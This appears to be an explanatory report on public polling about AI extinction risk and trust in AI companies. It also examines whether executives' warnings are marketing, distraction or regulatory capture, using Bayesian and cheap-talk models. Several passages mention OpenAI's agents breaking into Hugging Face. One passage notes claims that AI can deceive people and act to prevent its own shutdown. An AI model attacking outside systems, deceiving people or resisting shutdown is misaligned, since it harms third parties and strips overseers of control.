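For most people, distrust of AI executives goes together with fear of AI. The most likely exception is the 26 percent who see the warnings as marketing. Theirs is a narrower kind of distrust, and it may well go with doubting the danger. In the same poll, 63 percent rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as moderate or higher, so everyone who chose marketing could be among the 37 percent who did not. It would make sense if many were, since people who take the warnings for advertising have one less reason to believe them.

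Most people don't seem cynical enough to assume that everything AI companies do is selfish. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey in which CBS and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities named gaining power and replacing workers as reasons, and smaller majorities named advancing science and medicine and making everyday tasks simpler. Many respondents must therefore have credited the companies with both selfish and useful aims.

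Recorded answers suggest how one person can both fear AI and distrust the companies building it. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. The pollsters quoted Musk's claim that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Many took his warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him, and several said it was contradictory to warn about AI while building it. Their trust depended on what a company had done, however. Respondents from both parties praised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, even though the Department of War then blacklisted the company.

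### Are distrustful people more afraid than trusting ones?

The overlap alone doesn't show whether people who distrust AI companies also doubt the danger, because Quinnipiac's totals would be the same whether every trusting respondent feared for human survival or none did. Answering the question would require a cross-tabulation, a table that splits answers about danger by answers about trust. The closest available evidence compares groups, and it suggests that people who trust the companies tend to fear AI less.

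Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 and sorted them by how accurately they judged what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 79 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. Low scorers most often wanted the technology companies to decide whether and how to develop it, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations.

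One weakness of this comparison is that respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly measures whether someone believes alarming things about AI. Another is that it relies on group averages. Low scorers as a group trusted the companies more and feared extinction less, but the individuals who trusted the companies might not be the ones who were unafraid.

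In Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall compare individuals' trust in AI with their views on rules. They report that 80 percent of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Of this group, 30 percent trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. Among the 9 percent who preferred speed, 56 percent trusted it. This fits the suggestion that distrust strengthens the demand for rules, but the question was about trust in the technology, and someone can distrust a chatbot's answers without having any opinion of the company that made it.

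Many voters already both feared AI and distrusted technology executives by 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* describes a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters on 18–21 July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Eighty-two percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and three in four of both Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. More than half of the voters must therefore have held both views. Seventy-two percent wanted slower development and 8 percent wanted it faster.

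The 82 percent in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 74 percent in 2026 don't show that trust has recovered, because the polls aren't directly comparable. Trusting executives to regulate AI requires more confidence in them than trusting them in general, and one poll sampled voters while the other sampled all adults. A question that Quinnipiac repeated is a better guide to recent change. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents in March and 53 percent in late September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The summer's attack and the September warnings seem to have barely changed that opinion.

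### How the wording changes the result

The share of Americans who fear AI depends heavily on how pollsters define fear. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the lowest figure, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
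| Politico/Public First, September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 (Axios) | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% |
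| Verasight, June 2026 (Verasight) | They are very or somewhat concerned about AI that humans can no longer control or shut down | 85% |

These results conflict less than they appear to. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent can truthfully call it unlikely and still be very concerned. Amodei's estimate would not have put him among the 27 percent. Verasight's figure is high partly because its poll offered only three answers (very, somewhat and not at all concerned), two of which count as concern.

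Support for a halt changes even more with the alternative on offer. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Politico offered two options, and 48 percent chose pausing AI while 31 percent chose continuing to develop it. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Many people who pick a pause when given only two options would probably settle for something milder.

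A politician's name can also affect support for an AI policy. In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight described a bill that would transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. It told a random half of its sample that Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill, and the other half that an unnamed senator had. Among Republicans, support was 59 percent with the unnamed senator and 48 percent with Sanders.

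Because wording matters so much, it also matters who pays for a survey. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both want stricter control of AI. In the institute's June survey, the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which makes it unattractive. Sponsors with other interests can get more optimistic answers. Just Capital (2026), whose surveys compare the public with investors and corporate leaders, found that majorities of all three groups expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years.

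Sponsorship does not explain the main pattern, however. Quinnipiac University pays for all of its own polls (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and news organisations paid for several of the others. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead in technology, yet 80 percent of respondents to their poll put safety rules before speed. Quinnipiac normally uses live telephone interviews with randomly dialled numbers, whereas most of the other pollsters recruit people online, and both methods find that the public is frightened and wants rules.

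### Who people trust instead

Distrust of AI companies seems to lead more readily to support for government regulation than to confidence that the government will regulate well. When Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49 percent of respondents chose the government and 15 percent the companies. But two-thirds of Americans told CBS and YouGov in May that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. In an AP-NORC poll from before the midterm elections, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

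The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats supported a formal safety review before release. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 80 percent of Democrats but only 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. One plausible reason for the wider gap is that people asked what the government has done are judging a Republican administration. That can't be the whole explanation, because when AP-NORC asked about AI itself, about three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

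Surveys seem to conflict on how concern about AI varies with age. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, while the AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and older. The kind of worry explains part of the difference. In the Annenberg survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over, and young adults were also more pessimistic about jobs. In Verasight's survey, however, 56 percent of those 65 and over were "very concerned" about losing control of AI, compared with 34 percent of those under 30.

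Young adults were also the most suspicious of the companies' proposals, at 53 percent compared with 39 percent of the oldest group. But the young and the old were almost equally worried about losing control, at 85 and 86 percent, when Verasight's "very" and "somewhat" concerned responses are combined. Much of the gap in suspicion also disappears among people who gave an opinion, because older respondents more often said they didn't know. These figures are therefore weak evidence that suspicion makes people less afraid.

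Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Axios cites a 2023 KPMG study in which 86 percent of people in China, 70 percent in India and 60 percent in Singapore were confident in their government's ability to do so, compared with 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. People in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster, so the 86 percent could be too high. Also, people who trust their government to regulate AI may not trust AI companies.

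### Concern and votes

Widespread fear has not made AI a leading election issue. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but nearly all of them (25 percent of all voters) did not rank AI in their top two. They were hardly more likely than other voters to do so.

A voter allowed to pick two issues may name the cost of living and health care and still want Congress to regulate AI, so the poll does not show that voters "don't care", as Jain's title puts it. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. The poll also predates the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so AI may have mattered to more voters by November. But if few people chose a candidate because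 of AI, Speaker Johnson risked little by refusing to regulate it, even though large majorities favoured rules.

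## Are the companies' warnings a sales pitch or a bid for favourable rules?

The companies' warnings have brought them publicity, and the rules they ask for could help them against smaller rivals. But the people who now run OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI said they were afraid of AI before they had any AI products to sell, and many researchers with no stake in those companies share the fear. There is better reason to doubt the companies' promises and proposals than to think they made up the danger.

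People arguing about these warnings tend to merge three questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker profits, and whether the claim is true. A doctor with shares in a drug company can profit from a diagnosis that is both sincere and correct. In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined the theories of a corporate plot and concluded that "all of these stories are clearly false". Much of his evidence is about sincerity, while most of his opponents' evidence is about profit, so both sides can be right about much of what they say.

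### The warnings as advertising

The simplest accusation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Investors and customers pay more for a technology that they believe to be powerful.
2. A technology that could destroy humanity sounds extremely powerful.
3. AI companies therefore gain by warning that theirs could, and that is why they do it.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, gives the most careful version of the sales-pitch argument in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He says a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their products "to gin up investor interest". He adds that fear attracts cheap publicity and lets a company pose as the saviour whose own AI, unlike everyone else's, will be safe. Ng also describes how a person could drift into this unintentionally. A mild warning earns praise, the speaker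 makes the next one stronger, and after a while he feels bound to stay consistent. Such a person would be sincere. Ng concedes that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* bases its argument on timing. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about five kinds of grave risk from AI. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. A few months later, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would probably be able to build a better version of itself unaided. On the day Axios published his prediction, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic hoped to raise tens of billions more. Staff have also profited, with more than 600 current and former OpenAI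 employees selling shares worth $6.6 billion in a single sale.

The seventeen-day gap is weak evidence that Anthropic issues warnings to raise money. A company that warns every few weeks and raises money every few months will often do one soon after the other, whatever its motives. Supporting the accusation would require showing that warnings cluster before funding rounds, but The New Republic gives only pairs of dates.

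Stock-market listings are rarer, so they make a better test. In June 2026 the technology writer Karl Bode predicted that the warnings would get louder before OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company sold shares to the public (his *Selling You The End Of The World* calls the coverage "a lot of free marketing"). They did get louder, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. This supports Bode only a little, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon resigned in September, and either event would have made the warnings louder anyway. Anthropic also told its new shareholders almost immediately that it was delaying its next model, which is hard to explain as an attempt to support the share price, though a cynic would reply that the company had already sold the shares by then.

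Executives' private remarks are more revealing. If the warnings were advertising, executives should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. Coxon reported the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. He is one witness, with a cause to promote, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

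The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. He thinks this refutes the marketing theory, since a company that wanted to spread the message would let its employees spread it. His argument is weaker than he believes, because companies control what employees say about their products even when advertising them heavily, and a frightened engineer speaking without approval could easily scare customers away.

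Defenders of the warnings also point out that few technology executives give them. If talk of extinction sold products, they argue, the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia should have taken it up. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew richer. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in a 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" the only drawback he discussed was disruption to jobs.

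This shows that fear is not a good sales pitch for technology companies in general. It could still be one for Anthropic, which competes partly on its reputation for caution and would gain less by sounding like Microsoft. Altman's changes of tone are hard to explain if warnings of doom were bringing in money, but they do suggest that what he says in public depends on his circumstances.

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, explains that such criticism both depends on the hype and adds to it. For example, if a company says its software can read people's emotions from their faces, and a critic responds by warning of a government that knows what every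 citizen feels, the critic is advertising a product that doesn't work. Vinsel discussed the idea in a podcast episode that Vice titled *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. The episode's introduction describes technological doom as what "people tell you when they're selling something".

Criti-hype requires inflated claims but not bad faith, since a journalist or a worried academic can spread a company's claims without being paid. Someone who calls a warning criti-hype therefore assumes that the technology can't do what the warning describes, which is the point in dispute. In June, Bode mocked the idea of losing control of AI and wrote that if software escaped and did damage, the fault would lie with whoever had built it badly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is consistent with his view of who was to blame, but harder to reconcile with his view that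 the companies were exaggerating what their software could do.

### The warnings as a distraction

A second accusation concerns the harm AI already does:

1. The public and its legislators can attend to only a few problems at once.
2. AI companies cause harm today, and it would cost them money to stop.
3. Talk of extinction takes attention away from that harm, so the companies encourage it.

Bode's examples of present harm include automated systems that wrongly refuse medical claims, a flood of worthless online content, and data-centre exhaust that slowly kills minority residents nearby. He adds that stories about rogue machines shift the blame, because nobody needs to prosecute the company if a "sentient robot king" did it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, questioned at a conference in June 2023 how much attention the existential worries deserved. Her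 objection is common in newspapers, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops such criticism systematically.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes an academic version of this argument. It borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones, and argues that talk of human-level AI redirects attention and resources, concentrates control, and reinforces calls for unregulated progress. The last claim fits executives who say that America must get there before China, but not the warnings of September 2026, when the executives asked for slower progress and Amodei also asked for government help to achieve it.

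Lawmakers can focus on a far-fetched risk, but people who know the subject can correct them. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated emotion-reading software mainly as a tool for manipulating whole populations. The more ordinary danger was that an employer or the police would rely on it to judge someone, and knowledgeable campaigners persuaded the legislators to concentrate on those uses.

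The general claim that fear of extinction crowds out other worries has less support. In an experiment, reading about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms. Most Americans already opposed having a data centre built near them when Coxon's warning spread, and Senator Sanders wanted to restrict both data centres and superintelligence. At least in American politics, anger about one problem seems to have drawn attention to the other.

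Researchers also worry about both how people will use AI and self-improving AI. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society. But 64 percent also found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, but respondents did not have to choose between the two concerns.

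Some executives may have been glad to change the subject. But a company that wanted to avoid blame for refused medical claims would be taking a great risk by announcing that its product might kill everyone, because plaintiffs' lawyers could use the announcement against it.

### The warnings as a bid for favourable rules

The accusation of regulatory capture is the most popular of the three, and the strongest:

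1. Safety rules cost money, and the largest companies can afford them most easily.
2. The rules would be hardest on open-source models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it.
3. The companies that ask for rules are large and mostly sell models that customers cannot download.
4. They therefore exaggerate the danger to get rules that shut out their competitors.

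In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller likens letting Amodei shape AI rules to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Amodei has told the Senate that open-source models are on "a very dangerous path" and wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent tests. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules, and that customers would end up renting AI from a company like Anthropic. He also opposes controls on chip exports, which he says have spurred China to build its own industry. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more worried about the political effects than the commercial ones. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him calling "capture and centralized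 control of AI" the biggest danger, because a few companies would then control most of what people read and hear.

How much a rule favours large companies depends on how its cost grows with the cost of training a model. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's estimate that safety rules add at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs. If the cost is proportional, it wouldn't exclude smaller developers. But if testing and paperwork cost every developer $15 million, they would add 1.5 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar model and 15 percent to that of a $100 million one. Exempting smaller models removes most of this problem, but it doesn't help open-source developers whose models are too large to qualify.

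The companies' lobbying only partly fits the accusation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been asking European officials for lighter treatment under the AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In *AIs and alignment with human values*, Belshaw quotes a passage that criticises OpenAI for lobbying for less regulation while publicly advocating more, and also describes letting established companies help design laws as a clear path to regulatory capture. These complaints conflict, because a company that wants heavy rules to crush its rivals doesn't lobby for light ones. OpenAI may have wanted strict rules for future models and few for the products it was already selling, which would be convenient but not absurd. It may also have been most supportive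 of regulation when no legislature was close to passing any.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, offered a clearer test. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue if their models caused a catastrophe. It left small developers largely alone, so it would not have shut them out. If large companies wanted safety rules for competitive reasons, they had little to fear from the bill, yet Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

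Ng, who opposed SB 1047, pointed to a different conflict of interest, a prominent backer's stake in a business that would help AI companies comply with such rules. People who sell compliance services can gain from regulation even when the regulated companies lose, so a search for regulatory capture should extend beyond the frontier companies.

OpenAI argued at the time that Congress, not California, should write such rules. This points to another kind of capture, in which an industry asks for a mild federal law that overrides strict state ones. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls this override the industry's "long-standing ask". He describes a June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which offered the override in exchange for a federal version of the most ambitious state laws. Amodei's November 2026 proposal does not fit this pattern, since it would leave states free to go further, but it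 would still burden open-source developers at the frontier, as Miller feared in July.

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 damaged its credibility more than any of its lobbying. The company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards. That month it rewrote the policy and removed the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In little more than four weeks, its chief executive had warned the world about AI, and the company had raised $30 billion and dropped its best-known safety commitment.

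The change is strong evidence that Anthropic's promises give way under pressure, but much weaker evidence that its fear is fake. A company that used safety purely as a brand would have wanted to keep the promise on its website for as long as possible, especially in the year it planned to sell shares. A company that feared both AI and losing to less careful rivals might do what Anthropic did. But Anthropic may not have had to do it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and thinks the companies could stop on their own. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that the companies overstate how much of their problem is coordination.

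Someone can oppose the rules the companies want without believing that the companies exaggerate the risks. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses Anthropic of a "commercially useful" doomerism and of wanting to be a permanent gatekeeper, yet grants that most of those who fear AI are sincere. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for coalitions like the one behind bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans helped their illegal sales. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023. The distinction is harder to apply to Amodei, who could support rules both on principle and because they would benefit his company.

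### Fear before there was anything to sell

Alexander's best evidence is old. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before Amodei worked in technology, Amodei debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, in an exchange whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to work on the idea. In early slides, Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord for OpenAI, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

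After a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, Musk agreed to donate $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes that this was two years before critics first accused him of using warnings to win the technical race, and concludes that this conspiracy theory "falls flat".

This explanation doesn't fit 2015. But a person can come to a belief honestly and later find it useful, and Musk now owns an AI company that competes with the ones he warned about. The early evidence of sincerity is strongest for Amodei, because the proposal he made in 2026 closely resembles one he favoured in 2017, when he had no company of his own to protect. It is weaker for Altman, who wrote in a February 2015 blog post that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He seems to have meant it, but he was about to start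 an AI laboratory and presumably counted himself among the good guys. Sincere fear can lead someone to ask for self-serving rules, so Altman could have been sincere and still wanted them.

Alexander also cites people who left the companies and kept warning. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and someone willing to lose money to speak is probably not making a sales pitch. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

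They are not independent witnesses, however. Christiano was on Amodei's safety team at OpenAI, and the two wrote a paper together. Amodei was debating Yudkowsky in 2013. Alexander's own evidence gives some support to Karpf's complaint that these people talked one another into their conclusions, since the documents that prove Amodei's early sincerity also show whom he was talking to. If ten members of one circle agree, they may have only one or two separate reasons between them. Alexander needs witnesses from outside the circle, and he has some, but executives who dismiss the danger should face the same questions first.

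### Who gains from reassurance?

Companies that play down the risks can equally be accused of self-interest. Companies that sell chips or AI services lose money if governments slow AI down, and telling people that AI is harmless makes a slowdown less likely. By that reasoning, Nvidia and Meta say AI is harmless because they gain from saying so.

It is easy to show who profits from AI. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Ng says openly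 that he strongly favours open-source AI.

Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* offers some evidence of a motive for playing down the risks. According to Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and brought researchers, including LeCun, to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might do the world harm. This is also some evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising, since at least one technology chief thought that talk of dangerous AI would hurt his company.

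Alexander says the supposed corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. Investors had reason to agree by November 2026. When Digital Journal published Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), it also ran a headline about technology firms suffering a "bloodbath" as the midterm elections fuelled fears about AI. Alexander overstates his case, because a strategy can be profitable for years before it backfires, and a company with a big enough lead might accept tougher rules to keep it. But a public that fears AI wants to regulate it, and most companies spend money to avoid regulation.

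Alexander also finds an inconsistency among opponents of safety rules. Many of them say that rules would let China take the lead, yet they support selling China advanced chips, which he thinks would matter far more. Holding both positions makes little sense as a plan for beating China, but both are good for the business of a company that sells chips.

This evidence does not show that Huang or LeCun is lying, just as The New Republic's dates do not show that Amodei is. LeCun dismissed the danger long before he had his present company, so his early views count in favour of his sincerity, as Amodei's do. A listener can't reasonably treat Anthropic's interest as proof that AI is safe while ignoring Nvidia's. The listener should consider both interests, and how far to discount an interested speaker depends on what that speaker would have said if the danger were not real.

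### Researchers outside the companies

Without the interested parties on both sides, mostly academics remain. The two best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio has compared the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Hinton worked at Google until 2023, contrary to Alexander's claim that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but he gave up that job to warn people. Neither man learned about AI from Yudkowsky's circle.

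Two famous scientists may not be typical of their field, so the survey evidence matters more. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences about the future several times, most recently in December 2024, with results released in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18 percent and the median was 10 percent, so at least half the respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. According to Alexander, most respondents were academics without company ties, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

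Only about a tenth of the people invited took part. If frightened researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how frightened the field is. Critics have also objected to the project's funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement had backed campaigns about AI's existential risks. It also reports that some researchers suspected this funding had influenced the questions.

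AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers these objections with figures from its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 percent. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. The medians for researchers in industry and in universities were each at least 5 percent.

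That separate check is the best available answer to Karpf. People who can barely remember discussing superintelligence did not come to fear it through years on Rationalist forums. But they have not spent much time examining the question either, so their 5 percent is independent but not very well informed. It shows that alarm is not confined to the companies or to one online movement, but not that the danger is real, and AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough guesses. The checks also apply to 2023, and the response rate was lower in the later round.

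Outside researchers disagree widely about the risk. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 percent. Others considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

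## How much should a warning count when the speaker has a stake in it?

A warning deserves less weight, and sometimes none, when the speaker profits from it, though the profit is not evidence that the danger is unreal. The weight it deserves depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger.

### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger, and then hears an AI executive warn about it. The listener believes the executive would be 90 percent likely to give this warning if the danger were real and 30 percent likely if it were not. In 100 such situations, the danger is real in 10, and the executive warns in 9 of them. There is no serious danger in the other 90, and the executive warns in 27 of them. The danger is therefore real in 9 of the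 36 situations where the executive warns, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate from 10 to 25 percent.

Now suppose that warnings attract investors, so that the executive would warn with probability 0.8 even if there were no danger. The 9 true warnings would then be mixed with 72 false ones, and the estimate would rise only to about 11 percent (9 out of 81). If the executive were equally likely to warn whether or not there was danger, the estimate would stay at 10 percent.

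The estimate would not fall, however. A warning lowers it only if the executive is more likely to give one when AI is safe than when AI is dangerous. This could happen, for example, if companies with a dangerous product kept quiet to avoid regulation while companies with a harmless one boasted of its power. But people who call the warnings marketing usually mean that the companies would issue them whatever the facts were. If so, the listener should ignore the warnings and look for other evidence. Until then, the estimate stays at 10 percent, which may be a high enough chance of serious danger to act on.

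Listeners also learn almost nothing from the reassurance of a chipmaker that would call AI harmless in almost any circumstances. But a warning that hurts the speaker's own side can count for a lot. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he backed Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. It is hard to see what Anthropic gained from that admission shortly before it sold shares to the public.

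Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached their views separately. Suppose two executives would each warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. If they reached their views separately, their warnings would together raise the estimated probability of danger from 10 to 50 percent. If one is repeating the other, the estimate rises only to 25 percent, the same as after a single warning. So it matters whether Karpf is right that safety researchers talked one another into their conclusions.

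Nobody can measure these probabilities for Dario Amodei or Sam Altman, so the calculation can't settle how dangerous AI is. But it shows that people who disagree about an executive's warning should be arguing about those probabilities.

### Why words are cheap

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows more than a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender divides the possibilities into broad ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth.

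For example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 100 and every level is equally likely. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. An AI company wants them 10 points stricter, because strict rules hurt its rivals. If the government believed the company's figures, the company would add 10 points to each. The government would learn to subtract 10, the company would start adding more, and exact figures would soon be meaningless. In the standard version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, the company can credibly convey at most whether the danger is above or below 30. If the two sides' ideal rules differ by 25 points or more, it can't credibly convey anything about the danger.

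A speaker with a stake in the matter can therefore be more believable about whether a danger is large than about exactly how large it is. A listener might take Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent as evidence that he considers the risk substantial, but put little weight on the exact figures.

According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), cheap talk conveys no information when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, or when the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing regardless of the facts. The accusation that warnings are marketing assumes that AI companies fit the second case because they always want the public to be impressed. But executives share some interests with their listeners, since they would also die in a catastrophe and would prefer not to cause a smaller one that brings lawsuits. Their warnings can therefore carry some information.

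### What a costly act can show

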